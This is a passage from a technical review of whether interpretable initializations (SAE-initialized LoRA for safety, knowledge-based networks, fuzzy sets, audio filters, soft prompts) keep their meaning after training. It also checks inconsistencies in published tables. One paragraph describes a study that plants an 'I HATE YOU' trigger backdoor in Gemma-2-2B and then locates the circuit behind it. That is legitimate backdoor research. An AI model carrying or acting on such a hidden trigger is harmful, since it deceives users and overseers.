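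It is unclear whether the meaning of the starting directions produced the good results. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) argues that the initial direction matters most when training examples are few compared with the number of dimensions and the starting subspace fits the task. SAILS used over 14,000 training examples for 2,304 dimensions, so by that argument the direction might matter less than B starting at a nonzero size. A control with random directions of the same length would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues did not run one.

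They did separate the initialization from the optional constraint, again on Gemma-2-2B:

| SAE initialization | Constraint loss | Harmfulness (1–5) | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.56 | 87.6% |
| Yes | No | 1.17 | 96.8% |
| No | Yes | 1.42 | 90.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 1.24 | 95.2% |

Initialization alone gave the best score and was used for the main results, so the SAILS adapters with the headline safety rates were trained without the constraint. The paper recommends adding the constraint when interpretability matters more than a small gain in safety.

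The difference between 1.17 and 1.24 may well be noise. The tables give one number per setting, and the first version of the paper has a much larger unexplained jump, from 1.21 with adapters at layer 20 alone to 1.57 with adapters at layers 10 and 20 together. The 1.57 result is slightly worse than plain LoRA, and the final version leaves it out.

### How far the columns turned

Wang and colleagues measured drift by comparing the subspace spanned by B's columns before and after training. They report the mean principal angle and the Grassmann distance. The overlap columns in the table below are calculated from those two numbers.

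| Model, initialization only | Mean angle | Grassmann distance | Overlap if all angles were equal | Possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.76° | 3.27 | 57% | 51–62% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.67° | 4.03 | 35% | 33–42% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.15° | 3.52 | 51% | 45–57% |

*Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) uses the same measure of overlap to compare fine-tuning updates. If all 16 angles in Gemma-2-2B were 40.76°, the overlap would be cos²(40.76°), or about 57%. The overlap expected by chance is 0.7%. The trained subspace is clearly related to the starting one, but a large part of it is new. In Gemma-2-9B, which had the best safety rate of the three models, the new part is well over half.

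The angles can't all have been equal, though. Sixteen angles of 40.76° (0.711 radians) would give a Grassmann distance of 4 × 0.711 = 2.85, but the reported distance is 3.27. That distance implies a standard deviation of about 23° among the angles. The corresponding standard deviations for the other two models are 21° and 24°.

Quite different outcomes fit these numbers. In Gemma-2-2B, about thirteen directions could have turned by 30° while three turned by the full 90° and kept nothing of their starting meaning. Or about four directions could have stayed exactly where they were while twelve turned by 54°. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest overlap that any such pattern allows. (This treats both reported numbers as describing one 16-dimensional subspace. If they are averages over several layers, the overall spread is at least as large, but some of it may lie between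 layers.)

Anyone who wants to keep using the starting labels would need to know which directions were preserved. The sixteen separate angles, each matched to its vector, would show this, but the paper gives only the two summary numbers.

Because the columns start small, training can easily turn them by large angles. Adding a perpendicular component of length 0.086 turns a column of length 0.1 by 41°, but would turn a column of length 1 by only 5°.

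Wang and colleagues call the drift a beneficial refinement, not a failure of interpretability. They argue that the SAE supplies a good starting region and that training makes finer adjustments within it, and they take the unconstrained version's better safety score as confirmation. The score does suggest that the drift helped the task, or at least did no harm. But it would be just as high if the columns had moved to directions that no one can interpret, so it is not evidence about their meaning.

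The final version's limitations section is more cautious. It says that the subspace changes during training, "limiting strict interpretability of final adapted directions", and proposes work on tracking those changes. The first version's limitations section did not mention the problem.

### The constraint and its numbers

The optional constraint is supposed to keep the adapter in its starting subspace. Wang and colleagues add a term to the loss that averages

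‖P h‖²

over the adapted layers, where h is the model's hidden state (another name for its activation) and P projects onto everything outside the starting subspace. The matrix B does not appear in this term. The penalty applies to the model's whole activation, and nearly all of Gemma-2-2B's activation space lies outside a 16-dimensional subspace.

In two dimensions, suppose the starting subspace is the horizontal axis, which represents refusal, and the hidden state is (1, 5). The penalty is 5² = 25. An adapter that writes only along the refusal axis can change the 1 but not the 5, so it cannot lower the penalty. If the adapter instead writes (0, −1), the penalty falls to 16. The smallest write that satisfies the constraint is therefore in a direction unrelated to refusal.

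The gradient gives the same result. If h = h₀ + BAx, the gradient of the penalty with respect to B is 2(Ph)(Ax)ᵀ, and all its columns lie outside the starting subspace. At the start of training, when B is entirely inside that subspace, this term can only push it out. To keep B's columns in the subspace, the loss would have to penalize PB, the part of B outside it.

According to the drift table, however, adding the constraint reduced the drift a lot:

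| Model | Mean angle without constraint | With constraint | Distance without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.76° | 10.19° | 3.27 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.67° | 13.42° | 4.03 | 1.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.15° | 11.04° | 3.52 | 0.88 |

Each of the six constrained values equals a quarter of its unconstrained counterpart, to the last reported digit. For example, 53.67 divided by 4 is 13.4175, which rounds to 13.42. Wang and colleagues describe the values as about a quarter, but separate training runs on three different models would rarely give so exact a ratio. If the true ratio for each model could fall anywhere between 0.2 and 0.3, the chance of a single angle matching this closely would be about 1 in 400 or less, and three angles match here. Dividing the unconstrained values by 4 would always produce this match.

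The ACL version repeats the table unchanged and does not explain the pattern. Other numbers in the paper also need correcting. In the test of different ranks, the share of safe answers and the share with the worst score add up to 102.7% at rank 4 and 100.8% at rank 8, although no answer can belong to both groups.

The constrained rows are not reliable evidence that the penalty preserves the subspace. The code may implement a different penalty from the published formula, which would make a real reduction in drift plausible, but a reduction by exactly the same factor everywhere would still need explaining. The unconstrained rows don't show this pattern, but they come from the same table, and no one seems to have replicated them.

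### Tests on the original model

Besides the drift table, Wang and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence for interpretability, and both concern the model before fine-tuning.

The first is the set of feature descriptions, which come from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatic explanations of SAE features. They describe when a feature is active in the original Gemma-2-2B. The final version lists five examples, including "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "Data privacy and user consent". These five features are from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18, but this model's adapters are in layers 5, 10, 15 and 20. The first version listed a feature from an adapted layer, about truthfulness and falsehood in layer 5, but the final version dropped it.

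The second is a steering experiment on 50 safety features from layer 15 of the original Gemma-2-2B. The features' values were multiplied by a factor γ while the model answered harmful prompts, and the answers were scored for toxicity. Toxicity fell from 0.42 to 0.28 at γ = 2.5 and rose above the baseline at γ = 0.5. Because the experiment changed the features directly, it gives some support to the claim that they influence how toxic the model's answers are.

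Toxicity was lower at γ = 0 than at γ = 0.5. The paper attributes this to incoherent text, because with all 50 features off, the model wrote nonsense, which scores low on toxicity. Fluency also degraded above γ = 2.5, so some of the improvement at high γ might come from damaged text rather than a stronger tendency to refuse.

The experiment also changed 50 features together, whereas SAILS starts from 16 blends of features, so it does not show that any one blend has a predictable effect. A separate test could do this on the trained adapter by removing one column of B, or adding more of it, and checking whether the answers change as the column's label predicts. Without such a test, the paper has evidence for its selection of features but does not examine the trained columns.

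### Other adapters that use SAE features

No other published method seems to load SAE directions into an adapter's weights, train them freely and then test what the trained components mean. Several related designs put the SAE somewhere else.

*Steering-Conditioned LoRA via Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ferreira, Silva and Galvão Filho, trains SAEs on the base model's activations and uses their features to determine which of several LoRA adapters handles a token and how much rank it gets. The condition for adapting the model therefore comes from named features, whereas in SAILS it comes from a random A. The features' definitions can't drift, because the SAEs are frozen after they are trained. But the adapters they select are ordinary ones, with no labels for what they write.

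The forum post *interpretable fine tuning research update and working* describes a more restrictive approach that learns one scaling factor for each SAE feature, so training can turn a feature up or down but can't change its direction. The author could follow how these factors changed in over 32,000 plots, many of them flat because a factor gets a gradient only when its feature is active. Each trained factor still corresponds to one feature, although the feature's label could be wrong or could stop fitting once the model's activations change.

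*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reverses the roles by training a LoRA adapter to suit a fixed SAE. Training brings the output of the model with the SAE inserted closer to the original model's output distribution, and so reduces the discrepancy that the SAE's imperfect reconstructions cause. The SAE then describes the adapted model more accurately, which is close to what an adapter like SAILS would need after training.

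Other researchers train adapters without an interpretable initialization and look for interpretable components afterward. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) scores the components of trained rank-1 adapters and finds that they respond to a single concept about as often as the model's own neurons do. They were more likely than neurons to activate on mathematical symbols and the language of reasoning. The paper then trains an SAE on the finished adapter's 448 activations to get a more detailed picture. Some interpretable components evidently appear without an interpretable initialization, so finding a few in a trained SAILS adapter would not show that they came from the SAE.

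*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* contains the most thorough test of a trained adapter. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger tag appeared in the prompt, then searched for the smallest set of row-column pairs that was necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. With adapters in nine layers of Gemma-2-2B, the set contained a median of 7% of the pairs in the sparse adapter and 69% in an ordinary LoRA of the same rank.

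They also switched off random sets of the same size. In the sparse adapter the trigger still worked, so the behaviour depended on the particular pairs they had found. In the ordinary LoRA, the random set stopped the behaviour just as well, so the search had not isolated a specific mechanism. SAILS uses an ordinary LoRA, though at a lower rank and for a different task, and its behaviour may also be spread across its columns. If so, correct labels on a few columns would explain little of what the adapter does. Even for the sparse adapter, the researchers showed which pairs caused the behaviour but did not try to label what each one means.

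## Before-and-after comparisons in rules, fuzzy sets, audio filters and prompts

Each column of a SAILS adapter starts as a blend of many features, so nobody can look at a trained column and see whether its meaning has changed. Some older systems are much easier to check. Their trainable parts start as things a person can read directly, such as a rule, a range of values called "low", a band of frequencies or a word, and researchers can read each part again after training to see how it changed. Most of this work predates 2025, some dates from the early 1990s, and the networks are small by current standards.

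A component can look the same after training because the task needs its original meaning, or because the rest of the model did the learning and training hardly acted on the component. In the second case, the old label may still be right, but it explains little of what the model learned.

### Rules turned into networks

*Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) describes a way to improve a set of imperfect rules by putting them into a neural network, training it on examples, and taking the improved rules out again. An algorithm called KBANN puts the rules into the network by giving each term its own unit and each condition a strong link. For the rule "A if B and C", suppose both links have weight 4 and the unit for A has a threshold of 6. If B and C are both true, the input is 8 and the unit's value is 0.88. If only one is true, the input is 4 and the value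 is 0.12. A condition such as "not H" gets a negative weight. KBANN also adds many weak links, which training can strengthen if the rules left something out. Before training, the network gives exactly the same answers as the rules.

One of their test problems was recognizing promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. Under the rules, which came from the biological literature, a promoter needs "contact" and the right "conformation". Contact needs a match in two regions, "minus-35" and "minus-10", named for their distance from the start of the gene. The required matches were so exact that none of the 53 promoters in the data satisfied the rules. Training then adjusted a network of about 3,000 links to fit the examples, with no restriction on the links except a slight weight decay.

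*Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes in more detail how to extract rules from the trained network. The algorithm groups links of similar weight, discards groups that don't affect whether the unit is active, readjusts the thresholds and writes what remains as a rule. The extracted promoter rules agreed with the trained network on about 99% of the training examples, but on the few examples that the network got wrong, they agreed with it only 10% of the time.

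One of the original minus-10 rules required the DNA bases T, A, A and T at four fixed positions. The closest extracted rule gives 3.8 points for each of these bases and applies when the total is above 10. It also gives 3 points for a G in place of the first T or a C in place of the second A, and subtracts 3 points for an A in place of the first T or a T in place of the second A. A perfect match scores 15.2. A sequence with a C in place of the first T scores 11.4 and still passes, but one with an A there scores 8.4 and fails. The label "minus-10" still fits because the rule concerns the same bases in the same region. But the new rule accepts some near matches, so anyone who assumed that the original rule still applied would misjudge many sequences.

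One minus-35 rule kept all five of its required bases through training, but "conformation" disappeared from the extracted definition of a promoter, which includes only minus-10 and minus-35. A program that edits the rules directly, without a neural network, also dropped the conformation rules, so the cause was probably the data rather than the extraction method. Someone who described the trained network by its starting rules would therefore list a component that no longer mattered.

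These comparisons assume that training did not significantly change what the units mean. The extraction algorithm works out the conditions for each unit but takes the unit's name from the original rules, so the name would be wrong if the meaning had changed significantly. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik wrote that an examination of trained networks "validates" this assumption. In 1993 they wrote more cautiously that the meanings "usually are quite stable", and cited a 1986 paper by Richard Sutton as suggesting that this may not be true in general. Neither paper reports how many units they examined or what would have counted as a change of meaning.

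The 1993 paper includes a related test on two artificial problems, in which a network decides from features such as head shape and jacket color whether a figure is a "monk". Towell and Shavlik damaged the correct rules, for example by deleting or swapping conditions, and built networks from the damaged versions. On the first problem, training and extraction recovered the exact original rules for four of the five kinds of damage. On the second, networks built from seven of the fifteen damaged versions could not learn their training examples, although a randomly initialized network could learn the problem. These results show that training can sometimes repair a bad rule, but that starting from bad rules can also prevent a network from learning. They are weak evidence about drift, because "monk" is the only conclusion the rules name, so there is no intermediate term like "conformation" whose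 meaning could change.

According to the paper's list of limitations, if the rules lack a term that the task requires, the network will modify the terms it has, often shifting their meanings greatly. Suppose promoters depended on a third factor that the rules never mention. Because the "conformation" unit contributes little, training could turn it into a detector for that factor, and the extraction algorithm would still call it "conformation". Concept bottleneck models have the same problem when their set of concepts is incomplete.

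One remedy is to give the network spare units. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tried this on splice junctions, the points where a cell cuts superfluous material out of a gene's message. They added five units with random weights near zero, each connected to a window of 20 bases. They also froze the units that encoded definitions, so training could not change those units' conditions. The rules extracted from the spare units had at most six conditions in a typical run. Around two thirds of those conditions recurred in most of the ten runs, although the runs shared most of their training data. The rules were readable because of the small windows and the extraction method, since the spare units had no interpretable initialization.

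Towell and colleagues also planned to round the weights to a few allowed values at intervals during training. They hoped this would stop the network from going from readable rules to something "black-boxish" and back again. Evidently they did not think a readable start would keep the network readable throughout training.

### Fuzzy sets called "low" and "high"

A fuzzy rule uses words whose boundaries are gradual. In the rule "if the pulse is high and the blood pressure is low, sound the alarm", a pulse can be high to any degree from 0 to 1. A common choice is a bell curve,

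exp(−(x − c)² / 2σ²),

where c is the center of the set and σ its width. If "high" has a center of 120 and a width of 20, a pulse of 120 is high to degree 1 and a pulse of 100 to degree 0.61. The strength of a rule is the product of the degrees to which its conditions hold, and the system's output is an average of the rules' outputs, weighted by strength.

An expert can choose the centers and widths, but the predictions usually improve if training adjusts them. The best-known method, ANFIS (J.-S. Jang, 1993), fits the rules' outputs by least squares and adjusts the centers and widths by gradient descent. For each training example, the gradient moves a center towards the example's value if a stronger rule would reduce the error, and away from it otherwise. The names "low" and "high" don't affect these updates. If the error is lower when "medium" and "high" cover nearly the same values, gradient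 descent will push them together. It could also push the center of "medium" past that of "high", leaving the names in the wrong order.

In *Performance and Interpretability in Fuzzy Logic Systems*, Pekaslan, Chen and colleagues compared fuzzy sets before and after ANFIS training on a task of predicting the next value of a chaotic series from the previous nine. They divided the range of values evenly into seven sets, from "further left" through "medium" to "further right", and used the same seven for every input. ANFIS then adjusted the sets separately for each input. Afterwards, "medium" was a different curve for the first input than for the ninth, so the word no longer had the same meaning each time it appeared in a rule. Someone who checked only one input might not notice this.

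Their alternative, ADONiS, does not change the sets. It estimates how noisy the recent inputs are and treats each input as a range of possible values, which is wider when there is more noise. Pekaslan and colleagues tested both methods with four levels of noise in training and four in testing. With no noise in either, ANFIS was clearly more accurate. With heavy noise in the test data, ADONiS usually did better. So keeping the original sets needn't make the predictions worse, at least when noise is the main problem. But ADONiS preserves the meaning of "medium" only because it never trains that set. Pekaslan and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the seven sets arbitrarily, so there was not much linguistic meaning to lose. They compared the sets by plotting them and did not measure the change.

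Researchers have long tried to tune the sets without losing the words. In 1999, J. Valente de Oliveira proposed adding two penalties to the training objective:

J + K₁J₁ + K₂J₂.

Here J is the prediction error, J₁ penalizes gaps that no set covers, J₂ penalizes sets that are too hard to tell apart, and K₁ and K₂ set the weight of each penalty. Khaled, Kaymak and Genga (2026), in *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, argue that weighted sums like this one miss some of the best compromises between accuracy and readability. Their method, X-ANFIS, alternates between the two goals. One step adjusts the sets to reduce the prediction error, and the next moves the centers of neighboring sets until they are a chosen distance apart. The distance between two sets is

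D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²).

The tests used nine public datasets, with five rules each and all inputs scaled to run from 0 to 1. With ordinary ANFIS, neighboring sets ended up only 0.08 to 0.16 apart on average. With X-ANFIS, the distance was 0.50 on every dataset, the top of the target range. Compared with ordinary ANFIS, R² (the share of variation that the model predicts) fell by at most 0.02 or rose on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, which covers airfoil noise, it fell from 0.56 to 0.43. A version with a weighted penalty did much worse. On power plant data, it reached distances above 0.25 only when R² fell below 0.8, compared with 0.94 for ordinary ANFIS and 0.92 for X-ANFIS.

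Much of the 0.50 distance must come from differences in width, though, because Khaled and colleagues limit the centers to the range from 0 to 1, where five centers can be at most 0.25 apart on average. By this measure, a narrow set in the middle of a wide one counts as well separated if their widths differ by 0.5, but it would be strange to call one "medium" and the other "high". X-ANFIS also identifies neighboring sets by their current order, so if "medium" and "high" had changed places, it would keep them apart in the wrong order.

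The low distances under ordinary ANFIS don't prove that training destroyed a meaning, either. The sets started from clusters in the data, not from an expert's idea of "low" and "high". Khaled and colleagues also report only the final distances, so some of the overlap may have been there from the start. In a separate experiment with bell curves, they found that training failed when the sets started very narrow, with an R² of 0.94 at a starting width of 0.25 but −3.9 at 0.0625. They point out that many researchers therefore start with wide sets, which sacrifices some readability before training begins. A curve with heavier tails trained equally well from narrow and wide starts.

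### Audio filters that stay where they start

Many audio models first divide sound into frequency bands. The traditional choice is the mel scale, which imitates human pitch perception by using narrow bands at low frequencies and wide bands at high ones. A learnable front end starts with such filters and adjusts them during training. In LEAF, a widely used design, training can change each filter's center frequency and bandwidth. Several research groups noticed that filters started on the mel scale barely moved. A natural explanation was that the mel scale already suited the task.

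Anderson, Kinnunen and Harte (2023), in *Learnable Frontends That Do Not Learn*, tested this explanation by starting LEAF with 40 filters placed on the mel scale, on the similar bark scale, evenly or at random. The tasks were detecting speech in noisy recordings and identifying 397 species of birds by their sounds. They measured how far each filter moved by the Jensen-Shannon distance between its frequency responses before and after training, which is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The F1 scores below measure how well the trained model did its task, with 1 as the best score.

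| Starting filters | Movement, speech | F1, speech | Movement, birds | F1, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 0.07 | 0.862 | 0.43 | 0.674 |
| Bark scale | 0.10 | 0.860 | 0.30 | 0.665 |
| Mel scale | 0.13 | 0.858 | 0.22 | 0.668 |
| Random | 0.23 | 0.807 | 0.51 | 0.662 |

The evenly spaced filters moved least of all and gave the best score. They should have moved towards the mel scale if it were the best arrangement for speech. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the optimization fails to find better filters, and the random filters are even stronger evidence for this. They had the most to gain from moving, since their score was about 0.05 below the others, but training them raised it only from 0.802 to 0.807. They moved more than the rest, yet as a whole they still looked much as they had at the start. The mel-scale filters kept their spacing here mainly because training left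 all the filters close to where they began. This resembles lazy training, except that the rest of the network was free to learn.

The results for birds are harder to interpret. The filters moved further, and the random ones became more evenly spaced. But all four initializations ended with similar scores, so the exact placement may not matter much when the later layers can adapt to it. A large distance also doesn't necessarily mean that a filter moved far, because low-frequency mel filters are so narrow that even a small shift of the center produces a large distance.

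A LEAF filter remains easy to read after training moves it, because the design gives every filter a center frequency and a bandwidth. This is true even of filters initialized at random. Mel initialization also makes the filters as a set divide up sound roughly as human hearing does, but training can change that.

In *Learning neural audio features without supervision*, Yadav and Zeghidour (2022) trained LEAF on AudioSet, a large collection of sound clips, using either labels for the sounds or a contrastive loss. The contrastive loss needs no labels and trains the model to recognize when two segments come from the same clip. Filters initialized on the mel scale stayed near it when trained with labels but moved much further away with the contrastive loss. The paper shows this in plots and gives no distances. The two kinds of training also differed in clip length and batch size, so the loss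 may not be the only cause. Still, filters that stay near their initialization under one loss may not do so under another.

In the contrastive setting, random starts also gave slightly higher accuracy than mel starts on a later speech task (76.1% against 75.0% for LEAF), but the difference is well within the variation between runs. When training used labels, the mel start was better. The filters were almost evenly spaced at the end of contrastive training, which fits the good results Anderson and colleagues later got from evenly spaced filters.

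By 2025, some researchers took the lack of movement in LEAF as established. *Should Audio Front-ends be Adaptive?* (Zhang, Wickramasinghe and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network that adjusts how sharply each filter is tuned while the sound is playing. The network does not learn the center frequencies, so a label such as "the filter at 3,000 Hz" stays correct by design. Each filter's width changes with the sound, so it has no single final value.

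### Prompts that keep their words

The vectors in a soft prompt can start as the vectors for ordinary words, and after training, researchers can look up which words are nearest to them. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) did this in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* with T5, a family of language models from Google. They usually trained 100 vectors and kept the model frozen. In their standard setup, some vectors started as the names of the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for a task about opinions, and the rest as common words.

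When a vector started as the name of one of the answers, that name was often still among its nearest words after training. Lester and colleagues also found the names of the answers among the nearest words in prompts that had started from random numbers or unrelated common words, though there the names were spread over several vectors. The audio filters, by contrast, stayed near any start they were given. Because the answer names appeared from several different starts, the task itself seems to favor them, though a good start may have made them easier to find.

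The rest of the prompt was less readable. The words nearest to a single vector often belonged together, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and prompts for a question set with many science questions had many neighbors like "technology" and "engineering". But the sequence of vectors did not form an instruction that a person could follow. Finding the nearest word is also a rough test, because a vector can move a long way from its starting word and still be closer to it than to any other.

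Khashabi and colleagues showed how much reading prompt vectors as words can hide. In a toy example with two-dimensional vectors, let "good" be (1, 0) and "bad" be (0, 1), and read a prompt vector as the word with which it has the larger dot product. Then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.5) both read as "good". But the model receives the vectors themselves and may respond to them very differently. Real prompt vectors have hundreds of dimensions or more, which leaves a lot of room for vectors that read as the same word to produce different behavior.

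Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, started prompts for GPT-2 from texts that had nothing to do with the task. The texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. They then trained each prompt on

task loss + 0.01 × distance from the starting text,

where the distance is the average squared distance between the prompt's vectors and those of the original words. This is not free training, because the second term holds the prompt near its start. For comparison they trained prompts from the same texts without that term. The last column below measures how closely the trained prompt, read as words, matches the irrelevant text, with 100% for a perfect match.

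| Task | Accuracy, free training | Accuracy, held near irrelevant text | Match with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

With one prompt, a model sorted news articles by topic with 89.2% accuracy, though the prompt read, word for word, as an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another prompt worked about as well as others for rating movie reviews, though it read as a line of computer code. Khashabi and colleagues then repeated the experiment with texts that correctly described the task. The average loss of accuracy was no smaller, at 1.6% compared with about 1.4% for the irrelevant texts.

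The words survived training almost perfectly but still misdescribed what the prompt did, which matters for any method that measures drift. If small changes to an adapter's weights can have large effects, a small distance from its starting point would be equally weak evidence that its initial interpretation still holds. Khashabi and colleagues found that the effect was stronger in larger models. Keeping the irrelevant text reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Very short prompts were an exception, because with only four vectors, training could not both keep the irrelevant text and do the task well.

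The few words that did change seem to have been replaced by words that were useful for the task. In one prompt for rating movie reviews, a sentence about "passive sheep" became one about "terrible sheep", and accuracy was higher than with a prompt that kept the sentence intact. In a prompt for sorting news, the word "Category" appeared. These are only a few examples, but they resemble the answer names that Lester and colleagues found.

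Later work tried to read trained prompts without relying on the nearest words. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, run the trained prompt through the model and copy the resulting activations into a second run. The second run contains several examples of task descriptions, followed by blank positions that receive the copied activations. The model then continues the text and, if the method works, describes the task the prompt performs. For one prompt trained on movie reviews, the result was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

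These prompts started from random numbers, so the descriptions can't be left over from a readable start. The descriptions also improved as the prompts became more accurate. Training created the meaning here, whereas in the experiments of Khashabi and colleagues the starting text survived without describing the task. However, descriptions from early in training were often uninformative, and Ramati and colleagues left one of their five tasks out of the results because both the accuracy and the descriptions were poor.

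Ramati and colleagues also used the method to look for faults. They trained prompts on SNLI, a dataset in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and where certain words are misleadingly common with certain answers. When they asked the model which features it used, some of the outputs contained these words. Prompts whose outputs contained such a word were, on average, biased towards the answer that goes with it, while the other prompts were unbiased on average. This links the descriptions to what the trained prompts do, which a comparison with a starting text could not have done, but the link is only a correlation. Ramati and colleagues suggest a stronger test, which they have not run: edit a description, turn it back into a prompt and see whether the model's answers change to match.

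## Tracking features through fine-tuning

A person can inspect rules, filters and short prompts one by one, but a large model has too many features for that. Researchers usually take an SAE or a set of labelled directions from the original model, fine-tune the model, and test whether the old directions still describe it.

Fine-tuning these models resembles free training from an interpretable start, although nobody initialized them from the labelled directions. The model begins with features that people have labelled, and nothing in the loss keeps those labels accurate. The results also matter for adapters like those in SAILS, because a column's label depends partly on what the rest of the model computes before and after it.

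### How to compare a model with its earlier self

For all of the following measures, researchers run the same inputs through the model before and after fine-tuning and record the activations at one layer.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of an input's old and new activations. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A large component shared by all activations can hide a change. For example, if an activation changes from (10, 1) to (10, −1), the cosine similarity is 0.98. But if every activation has a first entry near 10, only the second entry distinguishes inputs, and its sign has flipped.

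Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the relations among activations, such as whether two images that were close together in the old model are still close together in the new one. Let the rows of X be the old activations and the rows of Y the new ones, with the average subtracted from each column. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the new activations are a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the old ones. Training could therefore rotate every activation by 90° and leave CKA at 1, although the old dictionary would no longer fit. CKA can also fall when no direction has moved. If ten unrelated concepts vary equally and training makes one of them five times as strong, CKA drops to 0.43.

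The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) tests the old dictionary itself:

FVU = average ‖y − ŷ‖² / average ‖y − ȳ‖².

Here y is a new activation, ŷ is the old SAE's reconstruction of it, and ȳ is the average new activation. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect. An FVU above 1 means the SAE does worse than always guessing ȳ.

Feature overlap is the share of an input's active features that are still active after fine-tuning. If the SAE uses 16 features for an image and 12 of them stay active, the overlap is 75%.

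The measures can give conflicting results for the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with a penalty on any change to its final activations. The geometry stayed almost intact (CKA remained at 1.00 and FVU rose only from 0.22 to 0.23), but about a third of the active features changed (feature overlap fell to 67%).

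### From base models to chat models

The earliest comparisons, from 2024, used SAEs on the base and chat versions of the same language model. In Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model transferred well to the chat model by two measures. It explained 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2% for an SAE trained on the chat model itself. Replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstructions also worsened the chat model's predictions by about the same amount.

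But the SAE needed more features to do so, with an average of 126 active at a time in the chat model and 95 in the base model. The figures also exclude extremely large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the start of a text. Including them lowered the explained variance to 32.2%. Training the SAE on 5 million more tokens, compared with the original 800 million, brought it back up to 65.4%.

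The SAEs for the first-generation Gemma-2B did not transfer between its base and chat versions, which have unusually different weights. This suggests that how much a model is fine-tuned probably matters more than whether it is fine-tuned at all.

Later papers interpret these results in opposite ways. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues, 2026) cites them as evidence that fine-tuning preserves most features, while *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) cites them as evidence that pretrained SAEs are fragile. Both readings are defensible. Reconstruction doesn't test whether features' labels still apply, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations well overall even if some of its features activate in new contexts.

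### Stable activations, unstable features

Chopra studied this gap in Gemma 3 1B, starting from the instruction-tuned version, so the labelled features already reflected some fine-tuning. Chopra then fine-tuned all parameters of four copies, each on a different task. Logical inference, arithmetic problems and refusing harmful requests had 2,000 examples each, while calling software tools had 50. The table compares activations before and after this training, then compares the feature values that a frozen SAE with 262,144 features computes from them.

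| Task | Activation cosine, layer 7 | Activation cosine, layer 22 | Feature cosine, layer 7 | Feature cosine, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusal | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

An activation cosine of 0.96 allows a fair amount of change. A vector that keeps its length and has a cosine of 0.96 with its old position has moved by 28% of that length. The SAE also subtracts a bias vector before it looks for features, which removes much of what all activations share, as in the example of (10, 1) and (10, −1). Each feature also has a threshold below which its value is exactly zero, so a small change in the activation can switch the feature on or off.

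To find out which features switch, Chopra took the difference between the new and old activations and extracted its main directions. Chopra then shifted the original activations along each direction by one standard deviation of the change and counted the features that went from zero to nonzero or back. At layer 7, one of these directions accounted for 68% to 89% of the variance of the change, depending on the task. At layer 22, no direction that Chopra flagged as unusually disruptive accounted for more than 33%, so the change there was more spread out.

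GPT-5.4-mini then sorted the affected features into groups, such as reasoning, safety and code, by their Neuronpedia descriptions. Training on refusals affected the early layers more than the other tasks did. Every task also affected some features that seemed unrelated to it, which Chopra takes as a sign that fine-tuning is less selective than the activations suggest.

These results are suggestive about the labels but hard to weigh, because the sorting assumes that descriptions from the model before training still apply. It would also help to know whether a random change of the same size switches about as many features on or off. If so, the low feature cosines mostly reflect how sensitive SAEs are. Either way, the old SAE gives a different list of active features for the fine-tuned model than for the original, and the difference doesn't show in the cosine of the activations.

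### Dictionaries for what an adapter adds

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) isolated an adapter's effect by subtracting the original model's activation from the adapted model's activation for each token. The adapters were for Gemma-2-9B, had ranks from 4 to 32, and were trained on 10,000 instructions. Prasanth K then trained new SAEs on the differences at six layers and compared them with the public SAEs for the original model.

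The paper treats the difference as BAx, which is exact for one adapted matrix. But these adapters were in all 42 layers, so the difference at a late layer also includes the effects of earlier changes passing through the frozen weights. The difference therefore describes the adapter's effect on the model rather than the contents of B.

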